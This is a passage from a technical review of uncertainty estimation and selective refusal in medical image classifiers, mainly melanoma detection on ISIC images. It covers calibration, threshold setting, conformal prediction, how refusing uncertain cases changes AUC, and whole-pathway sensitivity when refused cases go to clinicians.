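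All five networks give lesion A about a 50% chance of being melanoma, so a sixth would probably do the same. A biopsy could settle the diagnosis, and an older photograph of the same spot might too. For lesion B, four of the five networks give near-certain but conflicting predictions, which suggests that the training images did not determine how to classify a lesion like this.

A rule based on the entropy of the average would correctly refer both lesions to a clinician. A rule based only on mutual information would retain lesion A, where the model's diagnosis is no better than chance. This may be why mutual information did poorly in Sadib and colleagues' study. They ranked the ultrasound images by uncertainty and averaged the error rate on retained cases over every level of coverage, which gave 4.5% with mutual information and 3.1% with the highest class probability. Mutual information is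 probably more useful for deciding which training images to collect than which cases to refer.

The split is also less clear-cut than the formula suggests. In the comparison by Koole and colleagues, lack of knowledge accounted for between 0% and 39% of the entropy on the same ISIC images, depending on the method. Networks trained on the same images can also share a mistake. If all five gave an image of a melanoma a 0.02 probability of being melanoma, the entropy would be 0.14 bits and the mutual information 0, so the case would look safe to retain.

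### Distance from known diagnoses

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so a model shown a disease absent from its training set still divides the total among the diagnoses it was trained on. One of them may get a high probability even though none is right.

Distance scores are meant to identify uncertain cases. A network reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer, and similar images usually have similar features. DUQ, one such method, learns a central point among the features for each diagnosis and scores a new image by its closeness to each center. It needs only one network and one pass of the image through it.

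Suppose a model scores each lesion's closeness to the melanoma center and the mole center on a scale from 0 to 1. One lesion scores 0.90 and 0.45, and another scores 0.02 and 0.01. The second lesion is far from both centers and therefore unfamiliar. But if the software rescales each pair to add up to one, both lesions get 0.67 and 0.33, and the values no longer show that the second is unfamiliar. Koole and colleagues computed entropy from rescaled values like these, and they acknowledge that this understates DUQ's ability to detect unfamiliar images.

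Another approach measures how far a new image is from individual training images. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021) tested this on the 2019 ISIC images, scoring each new image by how isolated it was compared with its nearest neighbors in the training set. Distance scores will not flag a melanoma that looks just like a mole, because its features are close to those of moles.

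### Networks trained to refuse

Developers can also train the network to refuse cases by giving it an extra output that means "refuse" and setting a smaller penalty for using it than for a wrong diagnosis. If the penalty for refusing is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the network does best by refusing whenever the chance of error is above 20%. With no penalty for refusing, it does best by refusing every case. Changing the penalty generally means retraining the network, whereas a clinic can change the threshold on a separate uncertainty score at any time.

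In *Joint Dermatological Lesion Classification and Confidence Modeling with Uncertainty Estimation*, Lee, Ko and Lee (2021) trained an ordinary classifier on ISIC images, froze it, and then trained a second network to estimate uncertainty as a variance for each of the classifier's features. The system gives less weight to features with a high variance, and it can combine the variances into a score for rejecting an image. Since the training did not include a penalty for refusal, developers would still have to choose a threshold for that score.

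### Calibration and ranking

To refer the most uncertain 20% of cases to a clinician, a model only has to rank cases by uncertainty, but to refer every diagnosis with less than a 95% chance of being right, it also needs accurate probabilities. A model can be good at ranking and bad at estimating probabilities, or the reverse. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, a model that gave every lesion a 2% probability of melanoma would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank them. The methods that Koole and colleagues compared ranked images similarly but differed widely in calibration.

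In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They grouped predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a group with 95% average confidence and 85% accuracy has a gap of ten percentage points.

One 110-layer network that classified photographs of everyday objects had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. Most of the networks tested were overconfident. A likely reason is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by making its probabilities more extreme.

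The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant, the temperature T, before applying softmax. In the softmax example, T = 2 turns the raw numbers 2 and 3 into 1 and 1.5, which raises the melanoma probability from 0.27 to 0.38. Using diagnosed images that were not used for training, developers choose the T that gives the correct diagnoses the highest probabilities overall (the lowest average negative logarithm). For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

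Temperature scaling never changes which diagnosis has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that raising the temperature raises the entropy of the predicted probabilities. They warn that if the model makes no mistakes on a small calibration set, the best-fitting temperature falls to zero and every prediction becomes completely certain. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

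For a single network with two diagnoses, temperature scaling also leaves the lesions in the same order of uncertainty. With T = 2, a wrong diagnosis at 0.99 drops to 0.91, but so does every correct diagnosis at 0.99. The most uncertain 20% are therefore still the same lesions, and calibration cannot fix a score that ranks errors badly. Sadib and colleagues found something similar with a slightly more flexible correction, which reduced the calibration error from 2.9% to 1.4% but changed the AUC only from 0.939 to 0.938.

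### Setting the threshold

Developers should set the threshold on validation data, which are diagnosed images kept out of both the training set and the final test. For example, to refuse 20% of 1,000 validation lesions, they sort the lesions from lowest to highest entropy and use the 800th lesion's entropy as the threshold. If that is 0.62 bits, the model will refuse any case above 0.62. They could instead choose the threshold that retains the most cases while keeping the error rate below a target.

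Developers must fix the entropy threshold before the test, because otherwise they would be choosing it and evaluating it on the same images. The 2016 ISIC test set contains 75 melanomas. A developer who could see the diagnoses could find the missed melanoma with the lowest entropy and set the threshold just below it. The model would then refer every melanoma it had missed to a clinician, and sensitivity on the retained cases would be 100%. The next 75 melanomas would have different entropies, and some that the model missed would probably fall below the threshold and not be referred.

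In each of five rounds, Sadib and colleagues used separate sets of images: 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for calibration, 400 for setting thresholds and 1,000 for testing. Their system sent an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much or if the predicted probability of cancer was in a middle range. They set the lower end of that range so that at least 98% of the validation images below it were benign. On the test images, this share averaged 97.8%.

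Even so, 400 images were too few to determine the threshold precisely: it varied from 0.01 to 0.38 across the five rounds, and the share of images sent to a radiologist varied from 23% to 39%. The thresholds also worked poorly on another dataset. The disagreement check was set to pass half the images but passed only 20.5%, and the system sent 83.7% of all images to a radiologist. That is cautious but saves very little work. A new clinic would probably have to set the thresholds again using its own diagnosed images.

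Studies of skin lesions have often chosen thresholds less strictly. Mobiny and colleagues varied the threshold across their test images, which is a fair way to show the trade-off but doesn't predict how well any one threshold will do on new patients. Ilyosbekov flags cases with an entropy above 0.5 without explaining why. Islam and Ferdouse (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification*, retain cases with an entropy below 1.0 and a highest class probability of at least 0.7. They don't explain their choice either, and they describe only a training set and a test set. Such thresholds do not carry over to other tasks. Their model distinguishes seven diagnoses, but with two diagnoses the entropy never exceeds 1 bit, so the same entropy limit would flag almost no cases.

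Combalia and colleagues conclude that it is hard to choose a threshold for detecting unfamiliar diseases without examples of them, and a validation set has no examples of diseases that nobody anticipated.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The model gives a set of diagnoses rather than just one, and the set should include the right diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

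The usual method starts with a calibration set of diagnosed lesions. *CutisAI* (2026) gives a common formula, which scores each lesion as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. With 500 calibration lesions and a 90% target, the developers sort the scores and take the 451st smallest. If that score is 0.65, the set of possible diagnoses for a new lesion includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.35. A lesion with a melanoma probability of 0.80 gets the set "melanoma", and one with 0.55 gets "melanoma or not melanoma", which amounts to a refusal. For a two-way diagnosis, this version of conformal prediction therefore just chooses the two thresholds, here 0.35 and 0.65.

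The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its prediction sets will be larger. But it requires the calibration lesions and the new lesions to be interchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together before dividing them. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that a clinic whose calibration set is unrepresentative by chance can fall well below the target. With 100 calibration lesions and a 90% target, the share of new lesions whose prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis will usually be between about 84% and 95%.

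*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows that conformal prediction's guarantee does not apply to each diagnosis separately. On HAM10000, the prediction sets included the correct diagnosis more often than promised for moles and less often for every other diagnosis, including melanoma. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, a 98% guarantee could hold even if the sets left out melanoma for every patient who had it. Calibrating separately on melanomas would fix this, but it requires enough melanoma cases.

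The guarantee also does not ensure that the retained cases are diagnosed accurately. In an example from Mehrtens and colleagues, a model meets a target of including the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. It gives 80% of patients only the correct diagnosis, 10% both diagnoses, and 10% only the wrong one, so about 89% of its single diagnoses are right. Another model meets the same target by giving 90% of patients both diagnoses and 10% only the wrong one, so all of its single diagnoses are wrong. The second model is an extreme case, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

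The guarantee also failed when they applied the method to tissue images from other hospitals, and when they changed only how common each diagnosis was. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee. For refusal, they recommend a different procedure, which looks for a threshold that keeps accuracy on the retained cases above a target with a chosen probability. This is closer to what a clinic needs, but it can require a lot of calibration data. As the model refuses more cases, fewer remain for estimating its accuracy, and past a certain point the accuracy the procedure can guarantee starts to fall.

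## How high does AUC rise when uncertain cases are refused?

When a model refuses its most uncertain cases, its AUC on the retained cases usually rises, though by less than its accuracy does. *Melanoma Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* (Kim, Gaibor and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four sets of skin images. AUC rose by between 0.008 and 0.029 for the model that started with the highest AUC on each set. But if the condition is rare, refusing uncertain cases can lower AUC even while accuracy improves.

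### A ten-lesion example

Suppose a model scores four melanomas at 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3, and six benign lesions at 0.6, 0.45, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The melanoma has the higher score in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a melanoma and a benign lesion, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. In the other four pairs, the benign lesion at 0.6 outranks the melanomas at 0.55 and 0.3, and the benign lesions at 0.45 and 0.4 outrank the melanoma at 0.3.

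If the model refuses every lesion with a score from 0.4 to 0.6, it excludes one melanoma and three benign lesions. Each of the four misordered pairs included at least one of these lesions, so the nine remaining pairs are all in the right order. The AUC is now 9/9, or 1.00.

At a threshold of 0.5, however, sensitivity falls from 3/4 to 2/3, because the model now refuses the melanoma scored 0.55, which it had classified correctly, and still misses the one scored 0.3. The AUC reaches 1.00 because the benign lesions that scored above the missed melanoma have been refused. An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold separates the retained lesions perfectly. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 would do so here, but the clinic may not be using one in that range.

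### When removing a case raises AUC

In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) define the AUC of a model that can refuse cases as the usual AUC, calculated only on the cases the model retains.

Each melanoma outranks some share of the benign lesions, and AUC is the mean of those shares. In the example, the shares are 6/6, 6/6, 5/6 and 3/6, so AUC is 0.83. Removing a melanoma with a below-average share raises AUC, so dropping the one at 0.3 would raise it to 17/18, or 0.94. Dropping the one at 0.9 would lower it to 0.78. Dropping the one at 0.55 would change nothing, because its share equals the mean. The same reasoning applies to a benign lesion, using the share of melanomas that outrank it.

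Pugnana and Ruggieri prove two conditions, each of which guarantees that a removal raises AUC:

- For a melanoma, r/n ≤ AUC × p, where r is its rank counting up from the lowest score, n is the number of lesions and p is the share that are benign.
- For a benign lesion, t/m ≤ AUC − 1/m, where m is the number of melanomas and t is how many of them score higher than the lesion.

In the example, the first limit is 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.5. The melanoma at 0.3 ranks fourth from the bottom of the ten cases, and 4/10 is below the limit. The second limit is 0.83 − 0.25 = 0.58. Two of the four melanomas outrank the benign lesion at 0.6, and 2/4 is also below the limit. These conditions are sufficient for a removal to raise AUC, but not necessary. Three of the four melanomas outrank the benign lesion at 0.45, so it fails the second condition, but removing it would raise AUC slightly, to 0.85.

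A refusal rule can't apply the conditions to each lesion, because which condition applies depends on the diagnosis, which isn't yet known. Pugnana and Ruggieri therefore look for a range of scores in which removing a case raises AUC whether the case is positive or negative. The condition for positive cases sets the upper end of the range, and the condition for negative cases sets the lower end.

For a rare disease, this range is well below 0.5. In a set of images with 1.8% melanomas, like the 2020 ISIC training set, a model with an AUC of 0.95 has a first limit of 0.95 × 0.982 = 0.93, so only 7% of lesions score above the upper end of the range. If the model is well calibrated, its scores average 1.8%, so the upper end cannot be above about 0.26. Otherwise, the top 7% alone would bring the average above 1.8%. A rule that refuses the lesions with the highest entropy would start with those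 that score closest to 0.5. These lesions have some of the highest scores in the set and include many of the melanomas the model ranks best.

### Lower error with a lower AUC

Error rate and AUC can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Of 100 lesions, four are melanomas, with scores of 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05. Half of the 96 benign lesions score below 0.05, and the other half score between 0.05 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5 the model misses three melanomas, so its error rate is 3%. Three of the melanomas score higher than every benign lesion and the fourth scores higher than half of them, so the AUC is 0.875.

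If the model refuses lesions scored from 0.4 to 0.6, it retains 97 lesions and makes one error, a rate of 1%. But the only melanoma left is the one scored 0.05, and the AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing. Refusal removes two errors along with nearly everything the model had ranked correctly.

Pugnana and Ruggieri found something similar with real data when they predicted which of 37,500 borrowers would get into financial distress within two years. About 6.7% did. One rule refused the borrowers whose most likely class had the lowest probability. The other, AUCross, used the training data to estimate the range of scores where refusing cases raises AUC, then refused scores in the middle of that range.

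| | 99% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability: AUC | 0.861 | 0.738 |
| Highest class probability: accuracy | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| Highest class probability: share of retained borrowers in distress | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| AUCross: AUC | 0.868 | 0.904 |
| AUCross: accuracy | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| AUCross: share of retained borrowers in distress | 6.8% | 6.7% |

Both rules came close to their target coverages. At 75% coverage, the first rule had refused about three-quarters of the borrowers who got into distress. Predicting no distress for everyone would have been correct for 97.9% of the borrowers it retained, almost exactly as often as the model. AUCross raised AUC but hardly changed accuracy, so neither rule was better in every respect.

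The effect of refusal on AUC depends on more than how rare positive cases are. The first rule also lowered AUC, from 0.772 to 0.695, on a set of credit card records in which 22% of customers defaulted. On census records where 25% of people had high incomes, it raised AUC from 0.928 to 0.958. The census model was much better even without refusal, so it presumably left fewer positive cases among the low scores. One of the loan datasets had 1.8% positives, the same as the share of melanomas in the 2020 ISIC set, and the rule lowered its AUC from 0.585 to 0.536. But that model could barely rank the cases even without refusal, so its result is a poor guide to how a good melanoma model would perform.

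AUCross came within 0.02 of the best AUC possible from refusing a single range of scores on the nine datasets. Those datasets covered loans, incomes and everyday photographs, such as pictures of cats, and none contained skin lesions.

### The risk-coverage curve

Results at a single coverage give little evidence of how well an uncertainty score works, so researchers usually plot the error rate on retained cases against coverage. To draw this risk-coverage curve, they sort the test images from least to most uncertain and compute the error rate on the first image, then on the first two, and so on. A good score puts the errors near the end of the list, so the curve stays low until coverage approaches 100%.

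For the ten lesions above, with a threshold of 0.5 and uncertainty measured by closeness to 0.5, four points on the curve are:

| Coverage | Retained lesions | Errors | Error rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 60% | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

The error rate rises at first. Refusing the two most uncertain lesions, which scored 0.45 and 0.55, removes two correct diagnoses and no errors, because both scores are on the correct side of the threshold. AUC rises at the same step because the benign lesion at 0.45 scored higher than a melanoma.

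Sadib and colleagues also plot generalized risk, the share of all images that the model retains and gets wrong. In the example, this is 20%, 20%, 10% and 0%. It cannot rise as the model refuses more cases, because the denominator is always the full set of images.

The area under the risk-coverage curve is roughly the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, but the area depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how well its uncertainty score separates errors from correct answers. For a model that is wrong on 7.4% of images, the area would be about 0.074 if uncertainty were unrelated to errors, and about 0.003 if every misclassified image had a higher uncertainty score than every correctly classified one. A model with fewer errors can therefore have a smaller area even if its uncertainty score is worse.

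The area also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared the better of two small networks with the average of both on 917 images of cervical cells. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. Averaging cut the area from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and raised the coverage at which the model made no errors from 18.3% to 72.8%. But over all the images, the averaged model missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network. Someone choosing a model for cancer screening might reasonably prefer the single network if it had to classify every image, and the averaged one if it could refuse a quarter of them.

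### Before and after refusal on ISIC test sets

Mobiny and colleagues tested refusal on HAM10000 in 2019. Kim and colleagues later tested it on several test sets and reported AUC before and after refusal. In 1,296 experiments, they trained 24 types of convolutional neural network on 54 combinations of public datasets to classify images as melanoma or not melanoma. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of a single prediction. For each model, they chose the uncertainty threshold that gave the best average of two measures of how well its probabilities matched the outcomes.

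For each test set, the table gives the model with the highest AUC before refusal among the three the paper lists. The seven-point set is a public collection with labels for a seven-item melanoma checklist, and the last set comes from Kaggle, a site that hosts data and machine learning competitions.

| Test set | AUC | Error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2017 | 0.954 → 0.963 | 10.5% → 3.7% | 87.2% → 94.5% | 90.1% → 96.7% |
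| ISIC 2018 | 0.917 → 0.946 | 10.3% → 4.0% | 61.4% → 67.7% | 94.3% → 98.5% |
| Seven-point | 0.851 → 0.863 | 17.2% → 12.5% | 67.3% → 67.0% | 88.1% → 94.3% |
| Kaggle | 0.985 → 0.993 | 7.7% → 2.4% | 98.7% → 99.6% | 87.0% → 95.7% |

The AUC gains look small partly because AUC was already close to 1. On the ISIC 2017 images, the share of melanoma and benign pairs ranked in the wrong order, which is 1 minus the AUC, fell by about a fifth, from 4.6% to 3.7%, while the error rate fell by almost two-thirds. The error rate fell more because entropy is highest near a probability of 0.5, which is also where the model switches from one diagnosis to the other. A melanoma with a score of 0.02 counts as one error but can account for hundreds of misordered pairs, and an entropy rule will retain it because its entropy is low.

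The seven-point set shows the same pattern as the ten-lesion example. AUC and specificity rose, but sensitivity slipped from 67.3% to 67.0%, so the model was right slightly more often on the melanomas it refused than on those it retained. The drop itself is too small to matter, but the model still missed about a third of the retained melanomas. It also missed about a third on ISIC 2018, where sensitivity on the retained cases was 67.7% despite an AUC of 0.946. Lowering the threshold for calling melanoma would have helped more there than refusing more cases.

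Kim and colleagues do not report what share of each test set their models refused, but the error rates imply a minimum for the ISIC 2017 model. Even if every refused image had been an error, the model would have had to refuse about 7% of the images to cut its error rate from 10.5% to 3.7%. The true share was probably higher. The thresholds for these four models range from 0.11 to 0.2, and one passage suggests that these are the shares refused, which would put coverage between 80% and 89%.

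They also count refused errors as misdiagnoses prevented. For one network they report 353 such cases across the test sets, 52% false alarms and 48% missed melanomas. By this count, a model that refused every image would have prevented all its misdiagnoses, but a refusal prevents a misdiagnosis only if whoever sees the case next gets it right.

The results are probably better than they would be in a clinic, for two reasons. The listed models are the ones that scored best on the test images, out of a very large number. The networks were also trained on up to nine public datasets, several of which share images, and the paper does not describe any check for test images that also appeared in training.

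Melanomas also made up more than a tenth of the images in each test set and nearly half of those in the Kaggle set, judging by the published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy. Entropy-based refusal is least likely to damage AUC under those conditions. The networks scored up to 0.907 on the 2020 ISIC challenge, where melanoma is much rarer, but Kim and colleagues did not report results with refusal there, presumably because ISIC has not released the diagnoses.

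### Five uncertainty methods on pooled ISIC images

Koole and colleagues measured how refusal affected errors rather than AUC, but they reported coverage and compared several uncertainty methods. They collected 92,092 images from 18 sources in the ISIC archive. About 90% were dermoscopic, and the rest were ordinary close-ups and crops from whole-body photographs. They set aside 3,289 lesions with an indeterminate diagnosis and divided the others into training, validation and test sets, each with about 30% malignant lesions. The test set had 5,920 images.

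All the models used the same type of convolutional neural network. One was an ordinary network, and the others used five different methods of measuring uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and DUQ work as described in the previous section. DropConnect switches off random connections between units instead of whole units, and Flipout draws the network's weights at random from distributions that it learns in training. Of the five methods, all but DUQ made five predictions per image.

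| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under risk-coverage curve | Mean entropy, test set | Mean entropy, indeterminate lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.1% | 3.5% | 0.016 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Deep ensemble | 92.6% | 1.3% | 0.012 | 0.160 | 0.392 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 4.3% | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.233 |
| DropConnect | 92.7% | 5.7% | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
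| DUQ | 90.9% | 3.3% | 0.017 | 0.134 | 0.337 |
| Flipout | 86.8% | 2.0% | 0.034 | 0.255 | 0.420 |

The deep ensemble had the smallest area. Its error rate fell from 7.4% to 2.5% when it refused 20% of the images. It made about 438 errors on the full test set and about 118 on the 4,736 images it retained, so the refused images included about 320 errors, nearly three-quarters of the total, and about 860 correct diagnoses.

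The five-network ensemble did modestly better than an ordinary network, with an area of 0.012 against 0.016, but the ordinary network needed no extra computation. Flipout did much worse than the others, but its training was unstable and it made nearly twice as many errors as the ensemble. Those extra errors would have enlarged its area however well it ranked them.

The methods mostly assigned high uncertainty to the same images. Koole and colleagues ranked the images by entropy under each method and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.54, between DropConnect and Flipout, to 0.91, between DUQ and the deep ensemble. The choice of method may therefore not matter much if a clinic simply refuses the most uncertain fifth of its cases. It matters a great deal for a clinic that sets a fixed entropy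 threshold, because average entropy was more than six times as high with Flipout as with DropConnect.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the methods used the same network design and training images. They could all have been uncertain about the same images because of a shared gap in what they had learned. The indeterminate lesions are a more independent check, since their labels came from the institutions that supplied the images and no model had trained on them. Every method gave these lesions a higher average entropy than the test images, from 64% higher with Flipout to 269% higher with DropConnect. Entropy therefore tends to pick out these lesions, which a clinician should see.

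But some of the fall in error may reflect how easy the retained images were. For every method, the best predictor of an image's entropy was how doctors had confirmed the diagnosis. Lesions with histopathology had higher entropy, and 56% of them were malignant. Refusing high-entropy images would therefore tend to remove biopsied lesions and keep those that had looked harmless from the start. ADAE's AUC was also much lower on lesions with histopathology than on the full 2020 test set. A clinic that used a model only on lesions that doctors already suspected would have fewer easy cases to retain, so refusing 20% of images might gain it much less than five percentage points.

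Entropy can also depend on how someone took the photograph. Images from Royal Prince Alfred Hospital have a white background, while those from other sources have a black one, and they had the highest entropy and lowest accuracy of any source. Koole and colleagues replaced the white with black in 16 of these images, and the average entropy of the malignant-or-not prediction fell for all five methods. The sample was very small, and the edit also changed the contrast around the lesion. But if the background is responsible, an entropy rule would refer more patients from this hospital because of the background in their photographs.

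The most serious limitation is that an entropy rule would fail to refer many of the images that the methods most consistently misclassify. For each method, Koole and colleagues counted how many of the other four had misclassified each image. Average entropy generally rose with that count, but it dipped for the images that all four got wrong, where the models were also most overconfident.

There is too little evidence to say whether these findings hold on dark skin. The test set had almost no malignant lesions on the darkest of six skin types, and only three to six on each of the next two darkest.

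### Other results, and what cannot be compared

Few studies of ISIC images report both coverage and performance before and after refusal. The table includes results that lack one or the other, because the gaps affect what one can conclude. For Kim and colleagues, the table gives the upper limit on coverage implied by their error rates.

| Study | Images | Task | Coverage | Before refusal | After refusal |
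|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koole and colleagues | Pooled ISIC | Malignant or not | 80% | Error 7.4% | Error 2.5% |
| Islam and Ferdouse | HAM10000 | Seven diagnoses | About 75% | Not reported | Error 4%, AUC 0.99 |
| Ilyosbekov | ISIC 2019 | Eight diagnoses | Not reported | Error 14.4% | Not reported |
| Kim and colleagues | ISIC 2017 | Melanoma or not | At most 93% | Error 10.5%, AUC 0.954 | Error 3.7%, AUC 0.963 |
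| Kim and colleagues | ISIC 2018 | Melanoma or not | At most 93% | Error 10.3%, AUC 0.917 | Error 4.0%, AUC 0.946 |
| Lee and colleagues | ISIC 2019 | Eight diagnoses | 90% | Error 21.0% | Error 10.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | ISIC 2019 | Eight diagnoses | 80% | Error 21.0% | Error 9.3% |

Islam and Ferdouse report the highest AUC in the table, but they don't give the AUC before refusal, so we can't tell how much refusal raised it. Their model retained 1,508 of the roughly 2,003 test images. Their AUC also covers seven diagnoses, several of which are easier to recognize than melanoma. The model misclassified 10 of the 150 retained melanomas as moles.

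The figures from Lee and colleagues cannot all describe the same predictions. If a model is right on 79 of 100 images and refuses ten, its accuracy on the rest can be at most 79 out of 90, or 87.8%, and only if all ten refused images were errors. They report 89.2%. They used five splits of the data, and perhaps the accuracy without refusal is an average over all five while the other figures come from one split. Whatever the explanation, the drop in error from 21.0% to 10.8% overstates what refusing a tenth of the cases achieved. They also removed the least confident images separately within each diagnosis. If they grouped the images by true diagnosis, no clinic could copy the procedure, because it would need to know each diagnosis first.

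AUC can also refer to different quantities. Koole and colleagues report an AUROC, another name for AUC, of 0.889 for the deep ensemble. This is the probability that a correct diagnosis has higher confidence than a wrong one. It does not directly measure how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, so it is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 0.954.

"Coverage" is similarly confusing. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) use it to mean the share of cases in which a set of possible diagnoses includes the right one, as in conformal prediction. Their system chooses an action for every lesion in the 2019 ISIC images, such as routine follow-up or an urgent specialist appointment. It can refuse only to make a statistical claim about its own safety for a group of patients. They report that it sent 0.87% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas to routine follow-up.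 That is far lower than any error rate in the table, but the denominator contains only those cancers, and a system could reach 0% by sending everybody to a specialist.

Li and Yu show that error rates are hard to estimate from a small number of cancers, a problem that applies to all of these results. Their system sent none of the 42 squamous cell carcinomas in the calibration images to routine follow-up. After correcting for the number of claims tested, they could conclude only that the true rate of sending these cancers to routine follow-up was below 21.6%. Refusing uncertain cases makes the problem worse because fewer cancers remain among the retained cases.

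## What do results on retained cases leave out?

Results on retained cases leave out what happens to patients whose cases the model refuses. These patients still need a diagnosis, and the clinicians who diagnose them can also be wrong. Refusal can therefore greatly raise a model's published sensitivity without helping patients much.

### An example with 1,000 lesions

Suppose a model examines 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. If it has to diagnose all of them, it misses 15 melanomas and raises 135 false alarms. If it can refer lesions to clinicians, it refers 300, including 50 melanomas. On the other 700, it misses 2 melanomas and raises 40 false alarms. On the 300 referred lesions, the clinicians miss 10 melanomas and raise 75 false alarms.

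| Who decides, on which lesions | Melanomas found | Sensitivity | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all 1,000 | 85 of 100 | 85% | 135 of 900 | 85.0% |
| AI, the 700 retained | 48 of 50 | 96% | 40 of 650 | 93.8% |
| AI, the 300 refused (if forced to decide) | 37 of 50 | 74% | 95 of 250 | 62.0% |
| Clinicians, the same 300 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 75 of 250 | 70.0% |
| AI and clinicians together | 88 of 100 | 88% | 115 of 900 | 87.2% |

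A paper that scored only the retained cases would report a sensitivity of 96%. Sensitivity across the whole pathway, including the clinicians' decisions on referred cases, is 88%. The AI alone found 85% of the melanomas, so referral raised sensitivity by three percentage points, whereas the retained-case result would suggest a gain of eleven.

The whole-pathway figure is a weighted average:

Whole-pathway sensitivity = (share of melanomas retained × AI's sensitivity on them) + (share referred × clinicians' sensitivity on them)

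Here that is 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 80% = 88%. The AI alone would have found 37 of the 50 referred melanomas, so clinicians must find more than 37 (74%) for referral to improve sensitivity. If they found only 36, the clinic would catch 84 melanomas, one fewer than without referral, and the paper would still report 96%. For referral to improve specificity, clinicians must raise fewer than 95 false alarms among the 250 harmless lesions referred.

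Researchers can calculate both break-even points without involving clinicians if they record the diagnosis the model would have given for each referred case.

### How refusal changes the test

The model diagnoses each retained lesion exactly as it did before. Its error rate falls from 15% to 6% because the 300 refused lesions included 108 of its 150 errors. The retained cases are easier, so it is misleading to compare the AI's results on them with clinicians' results on the refused cases. In the example, the AI scored 96% and the clinicians 80%, but on the same 50 melanomas the clinicians found three more than the AI would have.

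Refusal also changes how common melanoma is among the cases the AI retains. Melanoma makes up 10% of all the lesions, 7.1% of the retained ones and 16.7% of the referred ones. If the AI's sensitivity and specificity had both stayed at 85% on the retained cases, the negative predictive value would still have risen from 98.1% to 98.7%, and the positive predictive value would have fallen from 38.6% to 30.4%. Sadib and colleagues recalculated the positive predictive value of their thyroid system for clinics where 5% to 70% of nodules are malignant, and it ranged from 29.3% to 94.8%. The recalculation assumes that the system would refuse the same share of cancers, and the same share of benign nodules, in every clinic.

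Melanoma is rarer among the retained cases because the model referred 50% of the melanomas and only 28% of the other lesions. This may be reasonable, since referring a melanoma is safer than missing it. But a hospital that knew only that the model refers 30% of cases would not realize that clinicians had to diagnose half of its melanomas. A system can also refer benign cases more often than malignant ones. In the thyroid study, where 71.5% of the images showed cancers, the system sent 708 of the 3,574 malignant images (19.8%) to a radiologist. The published totals imply that it sent about 60% of the benign ones. It wrongly advised against a biopsy for 14 cancers.

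Referring half the melanomas makes the sensitivity estimate for retained cases less precise. For 48 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%, compared with 90.2% to 98.4% for 96 out of 100. The estimate is even less precise where melanoma is rare. If a test set has 20 melanomas, and a model refers ten and correctly identifies the other ten, its sensitivity on retained cases is 100%, but the interval extends down to 72%. Whole-pathway results are uncertain too. If clinicians and the AI were equally good at recognizing the 50 referred melanomas, a difference of three in the number they recognized would still arise by chance at least a quarter of the time.

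Tuning the refusal threshold on the test images is especially misleading here because only two retained melanomas were missed. Refusing a few more lesions might exclude both and raise sensitivity from 96% to 100%.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when coverage differs or, as in Kim and colleagues' results, is not reported. Suppose a second model retains 900 of the 1,000 lesions and gets 63 wrong. Its 7% error rate is higher than the first model's 6%, but it refers only 100 lesions to clinicians. With the first model, the AI makes 42 errors and clinicians make 85, for a total of 127. The second model would lead to fewer total errors if clinicians got fewer than 64 of its 100 referred lesions wrong.

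### Inconclusive results in medical testing

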